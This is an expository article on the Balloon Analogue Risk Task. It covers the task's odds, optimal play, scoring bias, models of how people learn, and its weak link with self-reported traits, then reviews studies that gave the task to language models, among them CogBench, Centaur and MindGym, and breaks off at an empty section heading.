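# Language models playing the Balloon Analogue Risk Task and other sequential risk games

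## The balloon task and how people play it

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART) is a computer game that psychologists use to measure how much risk a person will take. The player pumps up a balloon on the screen and earns a little money with every pump. The balloon bursts at a point the player does not know in advance. If it bursts, the player loses the money earned on that balloon, so the player has to decide when to stop and bank it. Carl Lejuez of the University of Maryland and his colleagues published the task in 2002. It is now among the most common behavioural tests in research on decision making, addiction and the brain.

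In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same game to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also gave the models card, slot-machine and betting games in which the player must repeatedly decide whether to go on. Some of these studies compare the models' play with that of people. Others give a model a personality to act out, such as a thrill-seeker's, and check whether this changes how the model plays or only how it fills in questionnaires. Both kinds of study need human results for comparison, and those results are messier than the game's simplicity suggests.

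### The rules

In the usual version, a player gets 30 balloons, one at a time. The screen shows a small balloon, a pump and a button marked "Collect $$$". Each click on the pump inflates the balloon and adds 5 cents to a temporary bank. Clicking "Collect $$$" cashes out, which moves the money to a permanent bank, safe from later bursts, and brings up the next balloon. If the balloon bursts first, the player hears a pop, loses the money in the temporary bank and moves on to the next balloon. Details vary between laboratories. In *Behavioral and Electrophysiological Arguments in Favor of a Relationship between Impulsivity, Risk-Taking*, for example, players never saw how much the temporary bank held, whereas other versions display it throughout.

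The computer settles each balloon by a lottery, which *Harshness and unpredictability during childhood* describes for a 30-balloon version. It holds the numbers 1 to 128 and draws one at every pump without putting it back. When it draws the 1, the balloon bursts. The first pump therefore carries a burst chance of 1/128, the second 1/127, the third 1/126, and pump number i carries

1 / (128 − i + 1),

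given that the balloon has survived so far. Pump 128 would burst it for certain. The rising chances are another way of saying that every burst point from 1 to 128 is equally likely. A burst on exactly the third pump, say, needs two survivals and then a burst, which has probability 127/128 × 126/127 × 1/126, and that comes to 1/128 again.

Players learn none of these numbers beforehand. *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020) reports that players in the original experiment faced 90 balloons, 30 in each of three colours, and did not know that the colours had different burst ranges. Orange balloons burst at a random pump from 1 to 8, yellow from 1 to 32 and blue from 1 to 128. Every player got the same set of burst points, so that luck would not cause differences between players. Most later studies kept only the 128-pump balloon, because the narrow ranges of the other two leave people little room to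 differ.

### The best number of pumps

Suppose a player means to pump k times and then cash out. The plan succeeds if the burst point lies above k, which holds for 128 − k of the 128 possible burst points. Average earnings per balloon, counted in pumps, are therefore

k × (128 − k) / 128.

This is a parabola with zeros at 0 and 128. It peaks at k = 64, where it gives 32 pumps' worth of money, or $1.60 a balloon at 5 cents a pump.

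| Target k | Chance of reaching it | Average earnings in pumps | At 5 cents a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 9.2 | $0.46 |
| 20 | 84% | 16.9 | $0.84 |
| 30 | 77% | 23.0 | $1.15 |
| 50 | 61% | 30.5 | $1.52 |
| 64 | 50% | 32.0 | $1.60 |
| 80 | 38% | 30.0 | $1.50 |
| 100 | 22% | 21.9 | $1.09 |

Considering one pump at a time gives the same answer. A player about to make pump i has i − 1 pumps' worth of money at stake. The pump loses all of that with probability 1/(129 − i) and otherwise adds one unit, so the average change in earnings is (129 − 2i)/(129 − i). This is positive through the 64th pump and negative from the 65th on. Someone who knows the rules therefore has no reason to change plans partway through a balloon, because they learn only that it has not burst yet, and the plan already accounts for that.

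The curve of average earnings is flat near its top, so any target from 50 to 78 pumps earns more than 95 per cent of the maximum. Aiming for 64 every time is uncomfortable because about half the balloons burst, compared with fewer than a quarter when aiming for 30. A target of 64 is best only for average earnings, so a player who prefers a steadier income can stop sooner without making a mistake.

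Below 64 pumps, each further pump raises both the risk of a burst and the average earnings, so the number of pumps is hard to interpret as a measure of risk taking. If one person stops at 30 and another at 50, the second may be bolder or may understand the game better. De Groot lists this mixing of risk with expected value among the task's main defects.

### The usual score, and how it misleads

If a balloon bursts on its ninth pump, the player wanted at least nine pumps, but there is no way to tell how many more. Researchers therefore normally leave out burst balloons and report the *adjusted average pumps*, the mean number of pumps on the balloons that did not burst. In *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment*, Saloner, Morgan and colleagues (2022) gave the task to 259 adults and described this average as the most commonly used index of risk taking on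 the BART.

Leaving out the burst balloons also biases the score, because balloons with high targets burst more often. Suppose a player aims for 20 pumps on half the balloons and 80 on the other half, an average target of 50. About 84 per cent of the 20-pump balloons survive, but only 38 per cent of the 80-pump balloons do, so the average over surviving balloons is about 38. Including the pumps made on burst balloons would lower the average slightly further, to about 37.

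The size of the error follows from the survival rule. If a player's targets have mean m and standard deviation s, the adjusted average comes out over many balloons at

m − s² / (128 − m).

A player who aims for the same number of pumps on every balloon has s = 0 and gets an accurate score. The error grows with the square of s, and it grows faster for bold players than for timid ones. Someone who picks each target at random, with every number from 1 to 128 equally likely, intends 64.5 pumps on average but scores 43. An adjusted average in the low forties can therefore come from a steady, fairly cautious player or from one who chooses at random, and telling them apart requires the spread of pumps from balloon to balloon.

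### How far people go

People stop pumping before the point that would earn them the most on average. In the original experiment, players averaged about 28 pumps on the blue balloons, less than half the best number. They came closer on the riskier colours, averaging about 11 pumps on the yellow balloons, where 16 is best, and 3.5 on the orange ones, where 4 is best. Two later samples on the 128-pump balloon averaged 35 pumps (Hunt and colleagues, 2005) and 26 pumps (Crowley and colleagues, 2009). A player who always stopped at 28 would earn the value of about 22 pumps per balloon on average, roughly two thirds of the highest possible average.

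The scoring bias explains only a little of this. A player whose targets average 32 with a standard deviation of 15 would still score close to 30, and even the blind picker scores 43. Boredom is another possible explanation. The review *Adaptations of the balloon analog risk task for neuroimaging settings* points out that players may tire of clicking and stop early to finish sooner. But when students only had to watch a balloon inflate by itself and press one key to stop it, they did not wait longer than students who pumped by hand.

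Not knowing the odds probably matters more. Economists call a choice *risky* when the decision maker knows the probabilities and *uncertain* when they don't. De Groot argues that the BART moves from uncertainty towards risk as people play more balloons, at a speed that varies between players. Cautious players learn slowly, because someone who cashes out at 20 pumps doesn't find out whether the balloon would have held to 100.

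Players may pump more when they know the range of possible burst points, judging by one recent sample. In *The moderating role of legal emotions in the relationship between sensation seeking*, Wang, Zhang and Xu (2025) told Chinese students during practice that a balloon could burst after any number of pumps from 1 to 128. The 104 students whose data they kept then averaged 59 pumps on unburst balloons, close to the best number. The standard deviation was 40, though, so the average describes few of the individual students. The study also had no comparison group that played without the information, and its sample differed from the American ones in country, payment and number of balloons. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of treating 28 or 30 as the human number of pumps, since much depends on what the instructions reveal.

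A burst makes people more careful, at least for a time. Players who saw each balloon pop the moment it happened stopped sooner than players who learned of the burst only after the balloon had reached its full size, though this difference faded by the end of the session. De Groot warns that players who see too few bursts may take more risk. The first few balloons affect later play enough that *Heat stress impacts affective processes and risk-taking behaviour* describes using the same early burst points for every player. On a shortened task with a maximum of 64 pumps, the first three balloons had burst points of 37, 27 and 32. Some software now reports a separate "post-explosion adjustment" score, which compares pumping after a burst with pumping after a cash-out.

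### Beliefs about bursting, and appetite for the money

A player who stops at 30 pumps may think the balloon is about to burst, or may not care much about the extra cents. The adjusted average is the same in both cases. Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez (2005), in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task*, built a family of mathematical models that can, at least in principle, be used to distinguish them. Pleskac (2004), in *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models*, describes the four best models in detail. The version the three researchers settled on has three parts.

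The first part is the player's belief about q, the chance that a pump leaves the balloon intact, which the player assumes is the same for every pump. Before the first balloon, the player's estimate of q is a₀/m₀, as if they had already seen m₀ pumps, of which a₀ were safe. A large m₀ means a firm initial belief. After each balloon, the player adds the number of pumps made to m and the number of safe pumps to a.

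The second part is a value. The money from i pumps is worth i to the power γ (times a constant for the size of the payment), where γ = 1 means that every further cent counts as much as the one before and a smaller γ means that extra cents count for less and less. The player plans before touching the balloon and picks the number of pumps that maximises qⁱ × i^γ. A little calculus gives the target

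G = −γ / ln q.

Finally, the player follows the plan with some randomness. The probability of making pump i is 1/(1 + e^(β(i − G))), which equals one half at the target, G. The larger β is, the more consistently the player stops near G.

Suppose a player starts with a₀ = 98 and m₀ = 100, and so expects one pump in 50 to burst the balloon. If γ is 0.6, the target is about 30. If the player pumps 30 times and cashes out, the record becomes 128 safe pumps in 130 and the next target rises to about 39. If the thirtieth pump bursts the balloon, the record becomes 127 in 130 and the target drops to about 26. A burst on the fifth pump would have cut it to about 21. Once the record holds a thousand pumps, a single burst hardly changes the target. In this model, the caution that follows a burst is therefore ordinary learning, and it fades as evidence accumulates.

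Two players can both stop at about 30 pumps on the first balloon for different reasons. One expects a burst once in 65 pumps and has a γ of 0.47, while the other expects a burst once in 30 pumps and has a γ of 1. Bursts are rare in the early pumps of a real balloon, so the second player should quickly become less afraid of them and raise their target. The first player has less to unlearn. Researchers can therefore use the change in pumping from balloon to balloon to estimate belief and appetite separately.

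Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez fitted the models to data from 58 people who had also filled in questionnaires about risky habits. All four models fitted better than a simpler rule in which players raise their target slightly after a success and lower it slightly after a burst. The models with a constant chance of bursting fitted better than those with the true, rising chance, which suggests that people wrongly treat the sixtieth pump as no more dangerous than the sixth. In the preferred model, only γ and β, and not the belief parameters a₀ and m₀, correlated with self-reported risky behaviour.

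Pleskac worried that the constant-chance models might fit better only because they are mathematically more flexible. He therefore built a fishing game with the same pay-offs, in which he could change the odds and show or hide them. A pond held one blue fish among many red ones. Each red fish earned 5 cents, and the blue fish ended the trip and cost the player everything caught on it. The danger rose with every cast if players kept their catch, as in the balloon task, but stayed constant if they threw the fish back. Players could see how many fish were left on sunny days but not on cloudy ones. Only some of the models distinguished the two kinds of pond from the play of his 71 participants. Again, only the parameter for the value of money correlated with reported drug use, and Pleskac concluded that the learning in the original BART may obscure the task's link with risky behaviour.

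If he is right, much of the difference in how many times people pump comes from their guesses about the hidden odds of a burst, which is noise in a test of character. How people learn from wins and losses also remains an open modelling problem. In *The Scaled Target Learning Model*, Zhou, Myung and Pitt identify this learning as the aspect of the game that earlier models had trouble with, and propose a new model for it.

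### Naming the number beforehand

*Development of an Automatic Response Mode* (Pleskac, Wallsten and colleagues, 2008) addresses the scoring bias with an "automatic" BART. The player states a number of pumps before the balloon starts, and the computer then pumps until it reaches that number or the balloon bursts. This is the stated-in-advance format, which differs from the sequential format, where the player decides after every pump. The researcher has all 30 intended numbers on record, even for balloons that burst, so the player who alternates between aiming for 20 and 80 pumps now scores 50.

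Many people may already choose a number in advance when they play these games. After the fishing game, Pleskac asked his 71 participants which description best matched their strategy. Of these, 39 said they had picked a number of casts before each trip and mostly kept to it, while only 7 said they had weighed gain against danger before every cast.

The automatic format removes the bias, but it also stops players from changing their minds partway through, whether by losing their nerve at pump 25 or getting carried away at pump 40. De Groot, following Pleskac and colleagues, notes that deciding further ahead of the result may make choices less emotional and more planned. The evidence is mixed. Players in the automatic version aimed slightly higher than those who pumped by hand, but a study with the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, a similar game that also delays the explosion, found that the delay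 made no difference to how much risk people took.

Having players choose the number of pumps in advance can also remove much of the learning. *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART* used 20 balloons at a cent a pump, and its instructions gave the range of burst points and explained why 64 was the ideal number. After every balloon, burst or not, players also saw where the burst point had been. Someone who enters 35 under those conditions is rejecting the recommended number, which looks much more like a preference for safety than the same 35 in the original game. Someone who enters 64 may only be following instructions. Scores from one format are therefore not norms for the other.

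Researchers can keep the pump-by-pump decisions and still deal with the bias. They can rig the game so that most balloons burst only at the last possible pump, with a few early bursts mixed in to keep it believable. De Groot objects that players then see too few bursts and may take more risks. Alternatively, researchers can leave the game unchanged and use a statistical model that treats the number of pumps on each burst balloon as a lower bound on how many the player wanted.

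### Do pumps match what people say about themselves?

The BART owes much of its popularity to a finding in its first paper, *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (Lejuez, Read and colleagues, 2002). In that study, people who pumped more also scored higher on questionnaires of impulsivity and sensation seeking (the desire for new and intense experiences), and they reported more addictive, unhealthy and unsafe behaviour.

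People who score higher on sensation seeking or impulsivity tend to pump slightly more. *Individual Differences in Risky Decision Making* (Lauriola, Panno and colleagues, 2013) pooled 22 studies with 2,120 participants and found that pumping had a correlation of .14 with sensation seeking and .10 with impulsivity. A correlation of .14 means that one measure accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, the keener sensation seeker of two randomly chosen people will pump more about 54 times in 100. The paper attributes most of the disagreement between individual studies to random fluctuation and recommends larger samples.

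Single studies can differ widely from that average. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of .49 in their 104 students. The margin of error for a sample of that size runs from roughly .33 to .62, so chance does not easily explain the gap. Perhaps knowing the range of burst points reduces guesswork and makes people's choices reflect their personality more, as Pleskac's argument would predict. One small study cannot establish that, especially one using a short questionnaire of middling reliability, so the pooled figure is the better guide.

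In the largest test, reported in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) put 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin through a full day of testing that yielded 39 measures. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about attitudes and tendencies, including the Sensation Seeking Scale and the DOSPERT, which asks how likely people are to do risky things in different areas of life. Nine came from behavioural tasks, including the BART, a card-turning task and several kinds of lottery. The other eight recorded how often participants did things such as drinking, smoking and gambling. Other researchers have since used the balloon records from this sample to check how closely language models match human play.

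| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires with one another | .20 |
| Habits with one another | .18 |
| Questionnaires with habits | .13 |
| Tasks with one another | .08 |
| Tasks with questionnaires | .06 |
| Tasks with habits | .03 |

People's risk-taking was inconsistent even from one task to another. When Frey and colleagues ranked all participants from most to least daring on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost what random ranking would have produced. They extracted a general factor of risk preference from the questionnaires and the habits, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from a set of ability tests, but it explained little or nothing of how people behaved in the tasks.

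Noise pulls correlations towards zero, but it does not fully explain why the tasks and questionnaires correlate so weakly. Among 109 people retested after six months, task scores correlated .46 on average with the earlier ones, compared with .68 for the questionnaires and .85 for the general factor. Noise of that size would still allow a correlation of about .56 between the average task and the average questionnaire, far above the observed .06. Frey and colleagues corrected for noise measure by measure, and the gap remained. They are more open to the possibility that the usual stakes, a few cents a pump, are too small to reveal people's real attitudes to risk, and that people use different strategies in each game. Ralph Hertwig, a co-author, said in a statement carried by the German science news service idw that the tasks do not appear to measure risk preference across situations.

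That leaves two possible readings of the BART as a test of personality. The first is that pumping slightly reflects a person's character, which becomes visible once a model accounts for learning. Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez's results support this reading. The second is that the BART mostly measures how people handle this particular balloon task. Frey and colleagues' data favour the second reading, because lotteries with stated odds, where there is little or nothing to learn, also correlated weakly with the questionnaires.

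People's descriptions of themselves match their play only weakly. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 pumps, for example, a correlation of .14 means that someone two standard deviations above average in sensation seeking would be expected to make about eight more pumps per balloon than someone two standard deviations below. It is fair to hold language models to the same low standard, so a model that describes itself as a thrill-seeker and then pumps like everyone else is doing roughly what people do. The comparison is inexact because the human correlations come from different people, each with their own beliefs and habits, while an experimenter who rewrites a model's personality changes only the description given to the same model.

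## CogBench (2024): the balloon task given to many models

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the balloon task to 35 language models in *CogBench*, one of the earliest broad tests of this kind. CogBench is a set of seven cognitive psychology experiments rewritten as text for language models. It also includes several slot-machine games, a task about weighing evidence, and choices between money now and more money later. They later tested 40 models for the conference version and kept their main conclusion about risk. The estimates below come from the 35-model preprint.

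The models date from 2022 and 2023. Six were proprietary: GPT-4 and two older models from OpenAI, Claude-1 and Claude-2 from Anthropic, and Google's PaLM 2. The other 29 were open models that anyone could download, mostly versions of Meta's Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results show how that generation played.

### The game in text

CogBench used the three kinds of balloon from the original experiment, but identified them by the letters A, B and C instead of by colour. One kind has a 1 in 8 chance of bursting on the first pump, another 1 in 32 and the third 1 in 128, and the chance rises with every further pump. The researchers shuffled the letters so that a model's bias toward one of them would not distort the results. Each game had ten balloons of each kind, in mixed order, and each model played the game ten times by default. Every successful pump earned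 one point.

The prompt explains the rules and lists what happened on earlier balloons, for example that the model pumped balloon 2, of type C, four times and earned 4 points. The model then has to answer "Option 1" to skip, which means cashing out, or "Option 0" to inflate. It therefore decides one pump at a time, in the sequential format, and never names a number of pumps. (Asking for a number has its own difficulty. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a later experiment with steering, models rarely answered the balloon question with a bare number.)

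CogBench's models could not write out any reasoning before choosing, because the researchers limited each answer to one token (a word or a piece of a word). They also set the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always gave its most probable answer. The prompt printed in the paper lists balloon 5 as having burst after nine pumps and then asks what to do with balloon 5. This mistake may be only in the printed example, but it leaves unclear how the prompts described a partly inflated balloon.

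The models weren't told when balloons tend to burst, or even that the three types differ. People usually get a little more help. Millisecond, which supplies software for psychological experiments, warns players in its version that some balloons may burst after one pump while others may fill the whole screen. CogBench's prompt describes the goal as earning "as many points as possible without popping the balloon". A person would probably read this as a reminder that bursting a balloon loses points, but someone who took it literally would have a reason not to pump at all.

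### What good play would earn

The best strategy is to stop at 4, 16 or 64 pumps, depending on the kind of balloon. These targets earn an average of 2, 8 and 32 points respectively, or 14 points per balloon across the whole game. The third kind accounts for more than three quarters of the total, so a player who treats it as cautiously as the first gives up most of the available points.

The following figures assume that each burst point within a balloon's range is equally likely. "Pumps" includes those made on balloons that burst.

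| Way of playing | Points per balloon | Pumps per balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Never pump | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin before every pump | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Pump once, then cash out | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Aim for 26 on every balloon | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Aim for 64 on every balloon | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| Aim for 4, 16 or 64, depending on the type | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Never cash out | 0 | 28.5 |

If a player cannot tell the balloons apart, the best single target is 64. This target bursts every narrow and medium balloon and about half of the wide ones, or about 25 of the 30 balloons, but it earns more than a moderate target of 26. A player who learns how the letters differ earns about 30 per cent more than one who always aims for 64, and bursts far fewer balloons.

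A player who knows the three ranges but not which letter has which can learn this quickly. The probability that a balloon bursts on exactly its fifth pump is 1/8 for the narrow type, 1/32 for the medium and 1/128 for the wide. After such a burst, the odds are therefore 16 to 4 to 1, and the probability that the letter belongs to the narrow type is 76 per cent. A second burst within the first eight pumps on the same letter raises this to about 94 per cent. A balloon that survives its eighth pump can't be the narrow type.

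CogBench did not give its models the ranges, so they would have needed more evidence. But a player could pump the first balloon of each letter until it burst, which gives up only about 42 of the 420 points that perfect play would earn on average over the game. It would then be sensible to pump more on the letter that had lasted longest and stop early on the one that had burst soonest. A player who never pumps gets no evidence about when balloons burst, however many appear.

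### All or nothing

Coda-Forno and colleagues scaled every score so that 0 is a player choosing at random and 1 is the average person. All seven of the well-known models they discuss in detail struggled with the balloon task. Of the six tasks that had a performance score, GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached human level on all but the balloon task.

The models also failed in opposite ways, either taking no risk at all or risking everything every time. CogBench shows individual scores in charts, and its text singles out Llama-2-70 and Llama-2-70-chat, which is the same model after further training for conversation. The two earned the same number of points but had opposite risk scores. Opposite strategies can earn the same points because a model that never pumps earns nothing, as does one that never cashes out and so bursts every balloon.

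The adjusted average counts pumps only on balloons that don't burst, so it can't score a model that bursts every balloon. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore averaged the number of attempted pumps over all balloons, burst or not. This gives reckless models a score, but one limited by when the balloons burst. A model that would pump a thousand times gets 28.5 on average, because the balloons last an average of 28.5 pumps.

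The ceiling matters when comparing models with people. Someone who always aims for 28 pumps on the wide balloon has an adjusted average of 28, but makes only about 25 pumps per balloon when burst balloons are included. The human reference is also only an average, so it cannot show whether an unusual model still plays like some of the people in the sample. *CogBattery* (2026), a later comparison of 54 models with human data, classifies CogBench as using human means only for scaling.

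### Open and proprietary models

With so many models, the researchers could examine which features go with higher risk scores. They used a multi-level regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant and allows for groups of related cases. They had to account for these groups because many of the models were fine-tuned versions of one another. The features included the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data, training on code, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training.

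Being open lowered a model's risk score by 0.612 ± 0.11 (z = −11.4, p < 0.001). Coda-Forno and colleagues had expected open models to take more risks, because companies often add hidden instructions to their proprietary models, which might make those models more careful. They called the result surprising and suggested that various engineering techniques could be responsible, without identifying one.

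The finding is less certain than its p-value suggests. The six proprietary models came from only three companies, and 24 of the 29 open models descend from Llama 2, so the comparison is mostly between one open family and a few commercial products. Multi-level regression can account for similarities within a family, but it can't make up for the lack of other families. The researchers also acknowledge that details of some proprietary models were hard to obtain, which weakens the adjustment for size and training data.

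The extreme scores also make the averages hard to interpret. If most models either never pump or never cash out, a higher average for proprietary models mainly means that more of them never cash out. Those models earn nothing, and calling them more willing to take risks assumes that their choices took the possible loss into account.

CogBench gives numerical estimates in its text for how model size, human feedback and training on code affected other measures, but their effects on risk taking appear only in a chart. Larger models performed better on average across the tasks, with an estimate of 0.277. (The printed margin of 0.39 is probably a misprint for 0.039, given the reported z of 14.1.) Training on code had no substantial effect on performance. Models trained with human feedback were 11.7 per cent closer to people on average across all ten behavioural measures, but that average could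 hide a change in either direction on the balloon task. The Llama pair suggests that conversational training can radically change how a model plays, though a single pair cannot establish a general effect.

### Caution, confusion or habit?

Caution about losing points cannot explain why a model never pumps. An empty balloon holds no points, so the first pump risks none. If the balloon bursts, the player gets zero, the same as for skipping it. Even the most cautious player should therefore pump once, which would earn nearly one point per balloon. Skipping every balloon makes sense only if the player wants to avoid bursts for their own sake, perhaps because of the phrase about not popping the balloon, or has misunderstood the game.

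It is equally hard to attribute never cashing out to a taste for risk. A gambler accepts likely losses for a chance at a large win, but a player who never cashes out can't win anything. A newcomer might not realise this on the first balloon, but by the tenth, the prompt lists nine balloons that burst and earned no points.

A bias towards one answer is a simpler explanation for both patterns. A model biased towards "1" after "Option" will skip every time, regardless of the risk, and one biased towards "0" will pump until the balloon bursts. At a temperature of zero, even a slight bias determines every choice, so a model that gives skipping a 51 per cent chance always skips. The list of earlier balloons could strengthen the bias. After ten balloons with no pumps, the prompt contains ten examples of skipping, and language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts.

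The researchers shuffled the balloon letters to guard against this kind of bias, but they don't describe swapping the two answers, which would test for it directly. If a model that always skipped began to pump every time once "1" meant inflate, its risk score would only have measured a preference for a digit. Questions about the rules, such as how many points remain after a burst, could reveal misunderstanding. A model that passed both checks and still stopped early, but pumped the wide balloons more than the narrow ones, could much more plausibly be called cautious.

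CogBench's single risk score averages over the three balloon types, so it doesn't show that last difference. A player who aims for 28 pumps on the wide balloon, 11 on the medium and 3 on the narrow, which is close to the human averages in the original experiment, makes 12.3 pumps per balloon on average. A player who ignores the letters and aims for 20 every time makes 12.4. Their scores are nearly the same, but the first player has learned what the letters mean and earns 10.3 points per balloon, against 8.1 for the second.

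The average also discards the order of events. A model that pumps less after a few bursts can have the same average as one that starts with few pumps and adds more as balloons survive. Distinguishing them requires the number of pumps before and after each burst, for each letter separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied learning in one of their slot-machine tasks by estimating how strongly each model reacted to good and bad results. For the balloon task they reported only the average, so their results cannot show whether a burst made any of the models more careful.

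### Does thinking first help?

CogBench also tests two prompting methods. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model breaks the problem into steps before answering. In "take a step back" prompting, it first writes down the general principles involved. Both improved the models' handling of probabilities and their planning in another game. The researchers did not try either method on the balloon task, so it is unknown whether a few sentences of reasoning would have improved GPT-4's poor play.

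Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) partly answered this question with newer models. In *NeuReasoner*, they ran CogBench on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from 2025 that can either answer directly or use a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning first. They also tested their own prompting method, NeuReasoner, which has the model examine each question from several angles before answering. They compared it with two simpler methods that make the same number of calls to the model. One takes a majority vote among many answers, and the other repeatedly asks the model to reconsider.

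| Method, with thinking mode off | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.001 | 0.051 |
| Majority vote | −0.039 | 0.042 |
| Repeated reconsideration | −0.034 | −0.002 |
| NeuReasoner | 0.267 | 0.055 |

The scores measure points earned, again with 0 for random play and 1 for the average person. When answering directly, both models did about as well as random play, and the larger one had almost no advantage. Majority voting did not help, as one would expect if the models have a fixed bias, since voting makes a bias more consistent without correcting it. The smaller model improved with NeuReasoner but remained far below the human level. Each figure comes from a single session of the game, so small differences mean little.

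Javadov and colleagues found that Qwen3 did better on the balloon task with its built-in thinking mode than with their prompting method. This suggests that some of the poor play in CogBench came from making models answer immediately. The result doesn't show how reasoning helps. It could help a model understand the rules, keep track of earlier bursts or avoid a habitual answer.

Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, tested a newer group of models on the BART, most of them small and designed to pick from a list of options in one step without writing text. Random play earned 0.84 points, the same as choosing by coin toss earns on CogBench's three balloons, so the two versions of the task probably use the same or very similar odds.

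| Player | BART reward |
|---|---|
| Laya, Minitaur and Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00 each |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 |
| Intern-Decision | 0.74 |
| Random choice | 0.84 |
| CLM | 1.03 |
| Jev | 1.76 |
| Nox | 4.72 |
| Claude 5.5 (Haiku) | 6.27 |
| Reference | 10.49 |

Five of the seven open models did worse than chance, and three earned nothing. As with the Llama pair, a zero could mean that a model never pumped or that it never cashed out. Hou raises the problem of habitual answers in another task, where four models stopped immediately in all 23,750 rounds. Stopping was always the first option listed, so the models may have chosen it as much for its position as for what it did.

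The Claude model, the one that could reason before answering, did best. It still earned well below the reference, which is close to the 10.3 points that matching the human averages from the original experiment would earn. If the balloons are the same as CogBench's, a player could earn about 6.3 points by aiming for 12 or 13 pumps on every balloon, which is far too few for the wide ones, or by aiming for 105 every time.

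## Centaur and MindGym: how closely models match human balloon play

CogBench compared each model with the average person. Two later projects compare models with records of people's individual choices, but in different ways. In *replay*, researchers stop a person's recorded game before each choice and check what probability the model assigns to the person's next move. The game then continues with the person's actual choice, whatever the model would have done. In *closed-loop play*, the model plays its own game, so a model that cashes out after four pumps never reaches the fifth.

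Centaur, which researchers trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments, is the best-known model tested by replay, and it predicts human pumping fairly well. MindGym, a collection of psychological tasks for AI agents, uses closed-loop play, and the models tested in it stop after a few pumps. These are different models, but a single model could predict human pumping fairly well in replay and still stop after a few pumps in closed-loop play.

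### Predicting the next pump

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced their model in *Centaur*, a preprint that became a *Nature* article in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Psych-101 stores each session as text, with the instructions followed by every event and keypress in order. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original 70 billion. They trained these to predict only the human keypresses, which took about five days on one graphics processor.

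The balloon data in Psych-101 consist of 1,496,974 choices by 1,331 people. At 30 balloons each, they made about 37.5 choices per balloon. The data probably come from Frey and colleagues' Basel and Berlin sample.

Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing and measured how well Centaur predicted their choices, using the *negative log-likelihood*. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives pumping and cashing out 50 per cent each scores 0.693.

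| Predictor | Negative log-likelihood on the balloon task | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.0593 | 94.2% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.0753 | 92.7% |
| Cognitive model | 0.0922 | 91.2% |

The differences per choice are tiny because each balloon involves so many easy choices, but they add up over a typical balloon of 37.5 choices. Centaur assigns the whole sequence about 1.8 times the probability that Llama does, and about 3.4 times the probability that the cognitive model does.

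The cognitive model was a weak baseline, though. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with established models from psychology on many tasks, but for the balloon task they used a generic "rational model", which they also applied to tasks such as remembering digits. Its only input is the best choice at each step, and it gives one fixed probability of pumping when pumping is best and another when cashing out is best. It uses the same few parameters for every participant, and earlier bursts don't affect its predictions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Centaur predicts people's choices better than the learning models of Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez.

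### Why 98 per cent accuracy means little

MindGym's human data can be used to measure how predictable people's choices are in the balloon task. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, trained a small neural network on the balloon records from the Basel and Berlin sample. Before using it as a stand-in for human players, they tested it on 141 people whose games were not in the training data. It predicted 98.22 per cent of their choices correctly.

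A rule that always answers "pump" is just as accurate. The 141 people played 30 balloons each, or 4,230 in all, and made 157,919 choices. A player can cash out only once per balloon, so at most 4,230 of the choices, or 2.7 per cent, were cash-outs, and always answering "pump" is right at least 97.3 per cent of the time. About a third of the balloons burst before the player cashed out, which leaves roughly 2,800 cash-outs and raises the figure to 98.2 per cent.

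The negative log-likelihood does separate the network from the simple rule. Suppose a predictor gives cashing out a probability of 1.78 per cent before every pump, which is its overall share of the choices. It learns nothing about the player or the size of the balloon. Its score would be

−(0.0178 × ln 0.0178 + 0.9822 × ln 0.9822) ≈ 0.089.

| Predictor on MindGym's test set | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
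|---|---|---|
| Same 1.78% chance of cashing out every time | 98.2% | 0.089 |
| Logistic model, a simple statistical baseline | 98.19% | 0.0832 |
| Neural network | 98.22% | 0.0673 |

The network is better at identifying when a cash-out is likely, even though it almost never assigns cashing out a higher probability than pumping again. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts only the answer with the highest probability.

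The cognitive model's 0.0922 is slightly worse than the constant guess, so Centaur's beating it shows very little. Llama, which wasn't trained on human experiments, beats the constant guess with 0.0753, and Centaur does better still with 0.0593. The two sets of scores come from different groups of people, and cash-outs may have been slightly more or less common in Centaur's group, so small gaps between the sets don't mean much. Even so, MindGym's network, with a memory of just 24 numbers, achieves roughly three quarters of Centaur's improvement over the constant guess, so predicting balloon choices that well doesn't seem to require a model with 70 billion parameters.

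Llama's head start probably comes from the transcripts. By the tenth balloon, the text shows where the person stopped on the previous nine. If those stops were at numbers like 38, 41 and 40, a model that continues patterns will raise the probability of cashing out at around 40, whether or not it represents the risk at all. Much of the human-like behaviour in a replay test therefore comes from the person's own record.

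### Prediction without the instructions

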